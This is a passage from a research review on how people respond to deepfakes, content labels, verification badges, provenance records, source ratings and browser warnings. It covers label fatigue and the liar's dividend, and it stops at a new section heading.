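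None of these experiments tested the combination on a deepfake. If the updating explanation is right, a notice saying "this video is fake, and police have identified another driver" would probably clear Whittaker more fully than "this video is fake", because it gives viewers another account to replace the false one. This prediction is extrapolated from written stories, and what really happened often isn't known.

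### Damage to a reputation

The evidence is mixed on whether people who clear someone of a specific accusation still think less of them. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments with about 300 Americans each, who read 27 statements about a man named John. One statement said that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbours' tree, and a later statement retracted it. Only the story about the dog had a detectable effect after the retraction, with people liking John less and inferring worse things about him. The combined result of the three experiments was inconclusive.

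Participants in these studies read retractions saying that John did *not* have an affair, whereas people who read "this video is a deepfake" are told only that a recording is not genuine. A deepfake warning may therefore need to deny the claim as well as the recording's authenticity, although the false-witness experiments suggest that calling the content "likely to be false" is not enough.

Deepfakes have damaged real politicians' reputations even when viewers doubted the deepfakes were genuine. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands (*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, 2026). The experiments ran in three stages over a week in 2021. Participants saw either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic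 leader, sympathising with the people who stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that viewers found deepfakes of politicians much less believable than genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, because opponents' ratings had little room to fall. Viewers' broader political opinions did not change. A point-by-point fact-check immediately after the video made it even less believable but did not repair the politician's reputation. Showing viewers tips on spotting false news beforehand did almost nothing.

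The harm had mostly faded by the end of the week. That would limit the damage from a single clip between elections, but it would help little if a deepfake of a candidate appeared two days before a vote. Seeing the video twice also increased the harm among American participants, and real clips often circulate for longer than these did.

Although average belief in the video was low, the people who thought less of the politician may not be the ones who doubted it. A minority who were fooled could account for much of the fall. The fact-check result is evidence against this explanation, because if belief were causing the damage, a correction that reduced belief should have reversed some of it. But Petrova gives no effect sizes, and a small improvement could have gone undetected.

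*Beyond Credibility* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with 802 people. It compared a deepfake, a crudely edited video and a video taken out of context, all showing the same politician and carrying the same false message. Participants rated the deepfake and the crude edit low in credibility, but both still left people with a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their opinion of the politician.

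## Do verification badges and origin records make people believe the right things?

Unlike warnings, positive marks give people a reason to trust something, and the risk is that people trust more than anyone has checked. The table lists what five common marks are based on and, for each, a falsehood that could appear beside it even when the mark is accurate.

| Mark | What somebody checked | A falsehood that could still carry it |
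|---|---|---|
| Twitter's blue tick before November 2022 | That a particular notable person or organisation runs the account | A real senator's false claim |
| The same tick in 2023 | A phone number, a payment and some recent activity | An impostor's announcement |
| Signed provenance record | Who signed the file, and whether it has changed since | A genuine photograph with a false caption |
| Green shield from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites | The publisher's general standards | A mistaken article in a careful newspaper |
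| Browser padlock | That the connection to a web address is encrypted | A fraudster's copy of a bank's login page |

### Account badges

Twitter introduced its blue tick in 2009 to help people tell well-known accounts from impostors. Account owners had to be notable and prove their identity, for example with a photo of a driving licence. The tick did not mean that anyone had checked their posts.

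Most users seem to have understood this. Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019), in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 748 people in 2017 and 2,041 in 2018. In the second, each participant saw an invented account's tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about bacteria in soda fountains. The tweet carried a blue tick, the words "Verified account", or neither. Participants said whether the tweet made them more or less likely to act, for instance by eating at the restaurant.

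Of the people who saw the tweet with a tick, 53.1% were inclined to act on it, compared with 51.2% of those who saw no mark. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the confidence interval includes a rise of up to about seven percentage points. Only about half of those shown the tick could recall it afterwards, but those who had noticed it responded no differently from those who hadn't.

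When the researchers asked what the tick meant, 74.3% correctly said that it confirmed who owned the account, and only 5.9% thought it marked a trustworthy source. In the 2017 experiment, the share who linked the tick to credibility rose from 5.8% to 9.4% after participants read Twitter's definition, perhaps because it used the word "authentic".

Edgerly and Vraga found in 2019 that the verification tick made no significant difference to how credible people found a news tweet or its source, according to *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In an earlier survey by Morris and colleagues, participants did rate the tick as an important influence on whether they believed a tweet, but the survey asked about ticks in general and didn't test their effect.

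Ticks could still affect belief in cases these results don't cover. Vaidya and colleagues used invented accounts, and an unknown food critic has no reputation for an impostor to exploit, so confirming his identity does little to help readers judge what he says. Identity matters much more when a tweet appears to come from the police or a drug company.

Accounts that pass even a strict identity check can still post misleading content. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) found that verified accounts made up only 1.9% of the accounts that originated low-credibility content on Twitter, but drew almost 40% of its retweets. On Facebook they made up 4.5% and drew almost 70% of reshares. Verified accounts tend to have many followers, so the badge itself may have had little effect on how widely the content spread.

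### A badge anyone could buy

In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company began selling the blue tick for $8 a month and stopped asking buyers for proof of identity. Somebody bought one for a fake account in the name of the drugmaker Eli Lilly and tweeted that "insulin is now free". Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account, and Eli Lilly lost billions of dollars in market value in that time. Xiao and colleagues caution that it is hard to say how much of the fall the tweet caused.

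In January 2023, Xiao and colleagues asked 299 Americans what a Twitter account needed to get a blue tick. Most (57%) knew that it required payment, but 52% wrongly thought that Twitter still confirmed the owner's identity. Most also said they didn't know what the new gold tick for businesses (80%) or the grey one for governments (87%) meant. The researchers also tracked 2.85 million accounts and found that those promoting cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain a blue tick after the change to paid ticks. They suspect that some of the buyers were exploiting the confusion.

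Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I'm John Travolta…but I'm not John Travolta*, tested verification badges in a case where it matters who is posting. They showed 1,600 Americans two contradictory posts from accounts that looked equally authoritative, and chose at random which account carried a badge. In one pair, two accounts claiming to be the same police department disagreed about whether there was a bomb threat downtown.

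Of the participants, 43.9% thought the account with the badge was more likely to be right, and 24.1% thought the other account was. The rest thought either could be right. Because the researchers assigned the badge at random, it probably caused most of that gap. Vaidya and colleagues may have found no effect because their participants saw one tweet at a time and could judge it by its content. In this study, the badge was almost the only difference between the two accounts.

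Participants gave badges on Twitter and Facebook about the same weight (43.8% and 44.0% favoured the account with the badge), even though Facebook still required government identification and Twitter did not. Many had some idea of the difference. When asked how verification worked, 54.2% of the Facebook group mentioned identity checks, compared with 25.1% of the Twitter group. But they don't seem to have used this knowledge when they judged the posts.

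The researchers then described an imaginary verification policy and asked about the same posts again. When the policy required a government ID, 78.0% favoured the account with the badge, compared with 72.0% when a phone number or email address was enough. Restricting badges to notable accounts had a larger effect (80.8%, compared with 69.3% when anyone could apply). Charging for the badge was unpopular but had no detectable effect on credibility.

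People take account of the check behind a badge when someone describes it to them. But even when the check was a weak one, by phone or email, participants trusted the account with the badge far more than they had at first, probably because the questions had drawn their attention to the badge. Powers and colleagues worry that an impostor could gain trust in the same way by pointing to his own badge.

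A badge can also help a falsehood spread without making it more convincing. In January 2023, Twitter (now X) began prioritising posts from verified accounts. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argue that scammers can exploit confusion about the badge, and that the real danger is how X's algorithm treats it.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of the three grounds was X's misleading verification tick, according to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Act doesn't require platforms to verify anyone, as Poland's communications regulator, UKE, notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), but the Commission objected to X selling a "verification"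 mark that didn't confirm identity. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's plan to fix the violations, as BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports. The fine is still in dispute, and the United States says it will join Musk's attempt to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

### Provenance records

To sign a provenance record, a camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Other software can then use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under its design guidelines, a small icon appears in the corner of the picture, and viewers can click it to see the record's entries.

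Files can easily lose their origin records. Editing a picture in an incompatible program leaves a gap in the record, and a screenshot doesn't include the record at all. Platforms often remove the records too. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded files carrying standard AI-origin signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% of the uploads received a label.

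Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how people interpret records that survive. They asked 595 people in the US and UK to rate nine pictures and videos in a mock Twitter feed, then rate the same posts again with provenance records attached. About half saw only normal records. The others saw a mix of normal records, "incomplete" ones with a gap, and "invalid" ones that someone had tampered with. The researchers didn't explain these terms beforehand, and platforms often don't either.

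The table shows how much participants' agreement with the claim about each post changed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Record | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with only normal records | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a mixed feed | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

When all the records were normal, people became better at telling true claims from false ones: belief in false claims fell, while belief in true ones barely changed. The records were most useful for two deceptive pictures made by combining several images, because viewers could see the originals. Across all the feeds, agreement with the false claims about these pictures fell by 0.92 and 0.82 points.

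The records helped less when a genuine picture came with a false claim. One example was a real photograph of a meteor passing a volcano, with the claim that the meteor had fallen into it. For lifestyle posts without major edits, which included such pictures, agreement rose by 0.21 points but on average came no closer to the truth, so belief in false claims must have risen about as much as belief in true ones. People seem to have taken evidence that a picture was genuine as evidence for the claim about it, much as participants did with unlabelled human-made pictures in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

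The most troubling result is that participants trusted and agreed with true news articles less when the articles' origin records were flawed. Marking one article's record "incomplete" lowered trust by 0.48 points and agreement by 0.43. Marking another's "invalid" lowered them by 1.13 and 1.16. The comparison is fair because different participants saw the same articles with normal records. But only one true item had each kind of flaw, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for other items.

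As long as many programs don't support the standard, an incomplete record gives little reason for suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a news photograph has an 80% chance of being honest, and that 60% of honest files and 70% of deceptive ones have incomplete records. Learning that the photograph's record is incomplete should lower her estimate only to about 77%. A record that has been tampered with is a better reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the picture is false, since, as Feng and colleagues point out, someone could damage records deliberately to make honest pictures look suspicious.

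Participants rated their understanding of the records at 4.11 out of 5 on average, but their comments suggest they understood less than they thought. One wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with "something more condemning", such as "unreliable source", and others asked for a traffic-light system. The researchers tried 18 combinations of icons and wording and found no sign that any worked better than the others.

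The same posts with the same normal records also scored 0.08 points higher on trust and 0.09 higher on accuracy when other posts in the feed had incomplete or invalid records. This resembles the implied truth effect, except that here the posts that gained were also marked.

All the participants had seen a picture showing where to find the records, and a couple said they would not have noticed the icon without it. On a real feed, many people would probably never open a record.

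### Records that creators write themselves

A signed record lists edits but usually doesn't explain why someone made them. *Unspectacular Feed* tested a system in which creators explain their use of AI. They mark the altered parts of a picture, name the technique and its purpose, and can attach the original image. An automatic detector then estimates whether AI was involved, and viewers can see both the creator's explanation and the detector's estimate.

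In the first part of the study, 15 creators each posted three pictures about the conflict between the US and Iran, using background notes from imaginary reporters. Their records were often inconsistent or wrong. Given the same picture of a radar site, eight creators called the technique "scene simulation", four called it "scene reconstruction", and one chose "audio cleanup" for a still image. Three creators attached links to chat logs for this picture, but all three were from other tasks. A signature would not have caught these mistakes, because it protects a record from later changes but doesn't make the original entries correct.

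In the second part, 15 viewers rated nine posts. They were often comfortable with a disclosure but still distrusted the picture. For an AI-generated image of a world leader, they rated their comfort with the disclosure at 3.53 out of 5 and their trust in the picture's authenticity at 1.73. These ratings are compatible, since viewers can accept an honest explanation of how an image was faked and still consider it fake. All 15 found an ordinary photograph more credible than a fully generated image, but the pictures also differed in other ways. The study had no comparison group using an ordinary feed, so it can't show whether the system improved anyone's judgement.

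The study does give some reason to worry about the detector. Twelve of the 15 viewers believed the system could identify AI content accurately. In the researchers' own test on 400 images, the detector caught 73% of fully generated images but only 35% of AI-edited ones. The viewers never saw it miss an AI image, because the researchers chose only AI images that it had flagged.

More detail can also put readers off. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study in which detailed AI disclosures in news led people to check sources more but lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe, even though they said they preferred the detail. These measures can't show whether the news deserved the trust it lost, so they can't show whether the drop was a bad outcome.

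### Ratings of news sources

NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Its browser extension puts a green shield beside links to sites that score 60 or more, and a red one beside the rest. Because the shield describes the publisher, it can cover thousands of articles that no fact-checker has read, but it is only indirect evidence about any one of them.

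Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the extension in people's own browsers. In May and June 2020, they randomly offered some Americans an incentive to install it. A few weeks later, 3,337 participants completed a second survey, and the researchers also had records of the websites that 968 of them visited. Of those offered the incentive, 80% had the extension running both times the researchers checked.

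On average, the shields did not detectably change what people read, and all effects on news diet were below 0.08 standard deviations. The researchers also asked about ten widely circulated statements on Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. The extension changed belief in the true and false statements by less than 0.03 standard deviations, and it did not increase trust in the media.

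One likely reason is that most people had little room to improve. More than 65% of those with browsing records had visited no unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment, and the average score of the news they read was 87.6. They may also have seen few shields, since they spent an average of only 1.6 minutes a day on Google's results pages. And a shield beside a link can't correct rumours people hear from friends. Earlier experiments found that source ratings could affect how true a mock article seemed, but their participants saw the rating and the article together.

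The tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets may have benefited. Their average reliability score rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks afterwards. Aslett and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they had not planned the analysis in advance and the group was small (about 97 people, judging by the sample size). The gain was larger after 1 July, when the shields stopped showing ratings to anyone who hadn't paid. Participants may have learned which sites to avoid, but random variation in a small group could produce the same pattern.

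NewsGuard features these gains prominently in its own account but calls the two periods only the first and second two weeks, so a reader could easily miss that most people no longer had the ratings in the second period. The basic idea is still plausible, because people who regularly visit poor sources have the most to gain from source ratings. A proper test would recruit several hundred such people from the start.

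### The browser padlock

Web browsers used positive marks long before social media did. A padlock beside a web address showed that the connection was encrypted, so others on the network couldn't read what the user typed, but it didn't show that the site was honest. Vaidya and colleagues cite research in which people believed a website's content as long as the browser showed a lock. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which people confused encryption with proof of identity. In a 2021 study by Google, only 11% of participants understood what the padlock meant.

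Browsers also showed a stronger mark for companies that paid for an "extended validation" certificate. The issuer checked the company's legal identity, and the browser then displayed the company's name beside the address. Even this could mislead people, because company names aren't unique. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a second "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained a valid certificate in that name, which people could easily have mistaken for the payments company's.

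In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson and colleagues at Google described a large field experiment that removed the verified company name from the address bar for some Chrome users. Most measures of those users' behaviour did not change. The name could only protect people who noticed when it was missing, since a fake login page would usually have an ordinary padlock and no company name. That year, Chrome and Firefox moved the name to a panel that users have to open.

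Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023. By then most websites, including nearly all phishing sites, used encryption, so the padlock no longer helped people tell safe sites from dangerous ones. Chrome still marks unencrypted pages "Not secure". When almost every site passes a check, it makes more sense to mark the few that fail.

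## Do people stop heeding labels when they see many of them?

Marking only the few sites that fail a check also means people see fewer marks, which may help each one keep its effect. Label fatigue occurs when a label loses its effect as people see it often. Two processes can cause it, and people sometimes confuse both with a third.

Habituation means that the eye and brain respond less to a sight each time it recurs. Learned disregard means that a person notices a warning but ignores it, having found that similar warnings are usually wrong or useless. Avoidance means that a person takes the label seriously and skips the content.

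| | Habituation | Learned disregard | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person look at the label? | Less each time | Yes, at least briefly | Yes |
| Does the accuracy of earlier labels matter? | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What does the person do with the content? | Treats it as unlabelled | Treats it as unlabelled | Scrolls past it |
| What should help? | A break or a new design | More accurate warnings | Perhaps clearer wording |

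An experiment could distinguish habituation from learned disregard by showing two groups the same number of identical labels for three weeks. One group would see only correct labels, while a third of the other group's labels would be wrong. If both groups stopped heeding the labels at the same rate, habituation would be the likely cause. If the group that saw wrong labels stopped heeding them faster, that would suggest learned disregard.

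A label that works can seem ineffective when people avoid the posts that carry it. If the people who most distrust AI skipped every labelled post, a survey of those who watched would reach mainly people who don't mind AI, and their answers would show little effect from the label.

### Habituation to security warnings

The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second exposure and kept falling. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

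Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested whether attention to warnings recovers after a break. They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed, for example by gaining a red background or jiggling.

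Participants' eyes paused on a warning 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. The estimates imply that the number of pauses fell by about 0.76 over a day's four viewings and rose by 0.37 overnight, recovering roughly half of the loss. In the brain scans, the overnight recovery was no longer detectable by the fifth day. Attention to warnings that changed fell about a third more slowly within a day and a fifth more slowly across the week, but recovered no better overnight.

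People who look less at a warning may still obey it, because they may recognise it at a glance. People also don't normally view 260 images a day inside a scanner. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment with 102 American students. Every weekday for three weeks, the students downloaded and ranked three Android apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data. They saw just under five notices a day, about a third of which listed a risky permission.

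At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, that rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same notice design and 76% among those whose notices kept changing. A day or more without notices roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next risky app, though this result would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test.

None of the apps did any harm, so students may have learned that the notices didn't matter. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet the changing notices kept more of their effect. Their reply accounts for the 21-point gap between the groups, but not for the 11-point fall among students who saw changing notices. Even the gap may not be due to habituation alone, because students may have taken a notice that looked new for a new kind of warning and not applied what they had learned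 from earlier ones.

Habituation can also spread to warnings people have never seen before. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, asked 600 Americans to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs, and told them the pictures came from live websites. After each picture, participants had to click through a notice showing their score. A security warning replaced the notice after either the first picture or the fifteenth. People who had already dismissed 14 notices paid less attention to the warning and heeded it less, and the size of this effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notices. Other participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, which let the researchers rule out tiredness as the cause. By extrapolation, people used to ignoring small grey tags such as "Sponsored" may ignore an AI label in the same style the first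 time they see it.

### What people do with real browser warnings

Despite years of exposure, people still heed many browser warnings. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, reports that Chrome users heeded about four-fifths of warnings about malicious software. People heeded fewer warnings about insecure connections. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) gives 2013 rates of 30% for Chrome users and 66% for Firefox users. It also cites evidence that Chrome users often clicked through in 1.7 seconds or less. That speed is consistent with habituation, but someone who recognises a false alarm they see every morning on an office website would click just as fast.

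People often have good reason to ignore warnings they have learned to disregard. Weinberger and Felt believe that most warnings about insecure connections result from harmless mistakes, such as a badly configured website, not attacks. They quote a participant in an earlier study who ignored a phishing warning because it "looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore". Almuhimedi and colleagues found that people sometimes trusted a well-known site's reputation over a malware warning. Those people had weighed the warning against other evidence, so making it a brighter colour would probably not have changed their minds.

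*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. Users gave many different reasons for heeding or ignoring them, and no single problem, such as habituation, dominated. But habituation is largely unconscious, and people may not mention it when asked for their reasons, so the survey is weaker evidence that habituation doesn't matter than that other problems do.

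### How much have researchers shown for content labels?

Applying these findings to content labels is an extrapolation. A browser warning blocks the page until the user makes a decision, while people can ignore a label beside a post, so they might stop noticing labels sooner. But a mistaken label interrupts them less than a mistaken browser warning, so they may have less reason to resent it.

In a laboratory, people notice AI labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", sometimes wrongly, and others had no label. Labelled faces produced a stronger brain response within about a third of a second. People's eyes also paused on them more often, but more briefly, so people looked around more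 without looking for longer. These comparisons don't show how long labels keep attracting attention.

Labels get less attention when people are busy with something else. For example, about half of Vaidya and colleagues' participants couldn't recall the blue tick. They had seen only one tweet, so they hadn't grown tired of ticks during the experiment, although years of seeing them on Twitter could have contributed.

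The main experiments on content labels are too short to test whether people stop heeding labels after seeing many of them, and many showed each person only one to three labelled items. Aslett and colleagues put source ratings in people's browsers for several weeks and found no average effect on beliefs. That could mean the ratings never worked or that they had stopped working before the survey.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that attention to security warnings declined over a working week in much the same way as it does within a single session. A first test of content labels therefore might not need to last for months, as an hour in a mock feed with 60 labelled posts could show whether attention to them falls. It would be a weaker test of learned disregard, since people usually need time to discover which labels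 were wrong.

### Skipping content that might be AI

The evidence on avoidance is more direct. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 760 people in China. Each participant watched three short videos with no label, with the label "Content generated by AI", or with the label "Suspected AI, please verify". They then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "I will refuse to accept some similar content on social media".

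In the first experiment, the average avoidance score was 3.37 without a label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the "suspected" label. Only the "suspected" label differed reliably from no label, by 0.57 standard deviations. Its effect was larger in the second experiment, at 0.88 standard deviations, and the clear label again made no reliable difference. People in the second experiment were also more inclined to avoid videos when the labelling didn't match how the videos were made (3.96, compared with 3.31 when it did).

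Gong and colleagues argue that an uncertain label causes discomfort, which people relieve by scrolling on. Participants who saw the "suspected" label did report more discomfort and confusion. But the researchers measured discomfort and avoidance at the same time, after the videos, so we can't tell whether one caused the other. The words "please verify" may also have put people off by giving them extra work, which the clear label didn't do.

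These results matter for China's labelling rules, which require the word "suspected" in some cases. That wording accurately conveys the uncertainty, but it may reduce the audience for genuine videos that a detector wrongly flags. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they actually scrolled past videos. The avoidance also appeared after only three videos, so it isn't evidence of fatigue. Gong and colleagues call for longer studies to find out whether people eventually start ignoring labels.

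### Fewer, graded or varied labels

Browser makers have tried showing fewer warnings. When someone overrides a Chrome warning about an insecure connection, the browser remembers the decision for a while and doesn't repeat the warning for the same problem on that site. Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned users to have their decisions remembered for different lengths of time, and recorded their responses to 1.6 million warnings. They measured how often people who had overridden a warning heeded it when it came back, which they called the regret rate.

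| How long Chrome remembered the decision | Warnings heeded | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

The share of warnings people heeded probably rose partly because Chrome showed fewer repeat warnings. Suppose someone heeds one warning and also visits a badly configured site every day for a week, overriding any warning she sees there. If Chrome warns her on every visit, she heeds one warning in eight. If it remembers her decision for a week, she heeds one in two, even though her behavior is the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much more attention people paid to the remaining warnings.

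Showing fewer warnings makes mistakes last longer. Someone who wrongly overrides a warning during a real attack won't see it again until Chrome's record of the decision expires. Weinberger and Felt took the higher regret rate as a sign of such mistakes, though people may also have read the warning more carefully after a long break. In 2015, Google chose to store decisions for one week as a compromise.

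Chrome has since applied the same idea to warnings about sites with no encryption. When a user chooses to continue to a site, Chrome remembers the choice for 15 days and restarts that period at each visit, so a regular visitor may see the warning only once, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*. In a trial that Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) describe in *HTTPS by default*, the median user saw less than one of these warnings a week.

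Social media platforms can't easily copy this. A browser can skip the warning for a site the user has already made a decision about, but most posts in a feed are new. Platforms also can't drop a legally required label just because viewers are tired of it. Removing optional labels leaves more items unlabeled, and people may misread the absence of a label.

Platforms could instead grade their labels, with a prominent warning for a dangerous fake and a faint tag for a retouched holiday photo. The Batman experiment suggests that the two should look very different, so that people who stop noticing the tag still notice the warning. But somebody would have to decide which fakes are dangerous, and people may take the faint tag as reassurance.

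Grading labels by certainty is riskier, given how people reacted to "Suspected AI". Gong and colleagues recommend showing a label only when the system is confident enough to state that AI made the content. This would spare some genuine videos from suspicion, but it would leave more AI-made ones unlabeled.

Varying the design has the best experimental support, at least for security warnings over three weeks. But people recognise a label partly because it always looks the same, so a forgery is harder to spot if the genuine label can take 16 forms. The animations in some of Vance and colleagues' notices would also be tiresome on every tenth post in a feed. Changing the design also doesn't make labels more accurate. If a detector keeps mislabelling real photographs, people may look at the redesigned label for a few weeks and then learn to ignore it.

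## Can genuine evidence be dismissed as fake?

A detector that mislabels real photographs as fake helps anyone who wants the public to disbelieve a genuine one. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", argued more broadly in 2019 that once people know convincing deepfakes exist, anyone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake.

Claiming that genuine evidence is fake can be useful even if the claim fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers war crimes trials, in which a commander shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order may say that somebody cloned his voice. The judges may reject this, but the prosecution will probably have had to spend time and money proving that the recording is real.

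### What should a denial be worth?

The more common people believe fabrication to be, the more credible a denial is, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose 95% of people shown in fake damaging videos call them fake, as do 30% of those shown in genuine ones. A viewer who thinks 10% of such videos are fake should lower her estimate that a video is genuine from 90% to about 74% when a politician calls it fake. If she thought only 1% were fake, the same denial should lower her estimate from 99% to 97%.

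These numbers are invented, but they also show that the tactic can stop working if too many liars use it. If 95% of guilty people claimed to be victims of a deepfake, the viewer would learn nothing from the claim, and her estimate should stay at 90%. The claim would then be equally useless to an honest person who really was a victim.

Real audiences may give a denial much more or less weight than this, so researchers have tested how they respond.

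### Five experiments with real scandals

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on the subject and distinguishes two ways of calling a true story false. One is to create uncertainty about what anybody can know. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". The other is to rally supporters against an enemy. The same year, an American mayor, Jim Fouts, blamed his opponents for "phony" tapes of him insulting women and Black people, although experts had confirmed that the recordings were genuine.

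Between February 2021 and November 2022, the researchers showed 15,287 American adults a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the five experiments, some participants watched a short video of the remark and others read a transcript, while the other three experiments used only text. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or a statement, written by the researchers, that the story was false and misleading or that the video was a deepfake. They said whether they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him and donate to him.

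The table shows how much each kind of claim raised support compared with no response, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Text, uncertainty | Text, rallying | Video, uncertainty | Video, rallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | No detectable gain | No detectable gain |
| November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | No detectable gain | 0.14 |
| All text experiments with a no-response group | 0.17 | 0.21 | n/a | n/a |

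In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial. The rallying message, which attacked the politician's opponents, raised support in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations in his own and 0.17 in the other.

It is less clear that people supported the politician more because they doubted the story. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether he "really said" the words. When he didn't respond to the story, 44% thought he had said them, compared with 36% after the uncertainty message and 35% after the rallying message. Three earlier experiments used a vaguer question about belief in the story and found no detectable change. That question may have been too vague to detect one, or some people may just like a politician who fights back.

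The weak results for video are reassuring, but they have at least three possible explanations. People may find video harder to doubt. According to a later study, about half of the clips were also somewhat familiar to participants. People tend to believe what they have seen before. Finally, the denials differed, because the politician only had to call a written report untrue but had to claim that somebody had gone to the trouble of making a deepfake when he denied a video.

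The only gain from dismissing video evidence as fake came in the later experiment, just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been high. Awareness of deepfakes had also grown. The share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in November 2022. If awareness explains the gain, the dividend for video should have increased since then, because AI video tools have become far better and more common. This is an extrapolation from one positive result out of four.

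### Does the talk of misinformation add anything?

Politicians denied scandals long before anyone worried about deepfakes, so part of the liar's dividend could be the benefit they would get from any denial. Schiff and colleagues tested this in October 2021 with 2,996 people, who read about a scandal followed by the uncertainty message, a plain denial or an apology.

The uncertainty message produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. So there is little evidence that blaming misinformation works better than saying "I didn't do it". Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also have become more effective now that people expect to meet false stories, but their experiment had no data from an earlier period for comparison.

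They had also expected false claims of misinformation to damage trust in the media. Compared with no response, the claims had no detectable effect on trust. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty message than after the apology, and 0.09 lower after the plain denial. The apology may have raised trust, because it confirmed that journalists got the story right, while the denials left it unchanged. The effect of one false claim in a survey is also a poor guide to the effect of years of them. Trust was already low, with no more than a third of those who saw no response saying they trusted the media.

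In another of the experiments, with 2,518 people, some participants read the uncertainty message and then a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, which said it had found evidence that the politician did make the comments. Support was then no higher than when the politician gave no response (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). The fact-check had little to undo, although discussions of the liar's dividend often treat this as the most hopeful result. The message alone had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants also saw the fact-check immediately and saw no reply to it, whereas a real politician would probably respond.

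### A larger effect for video

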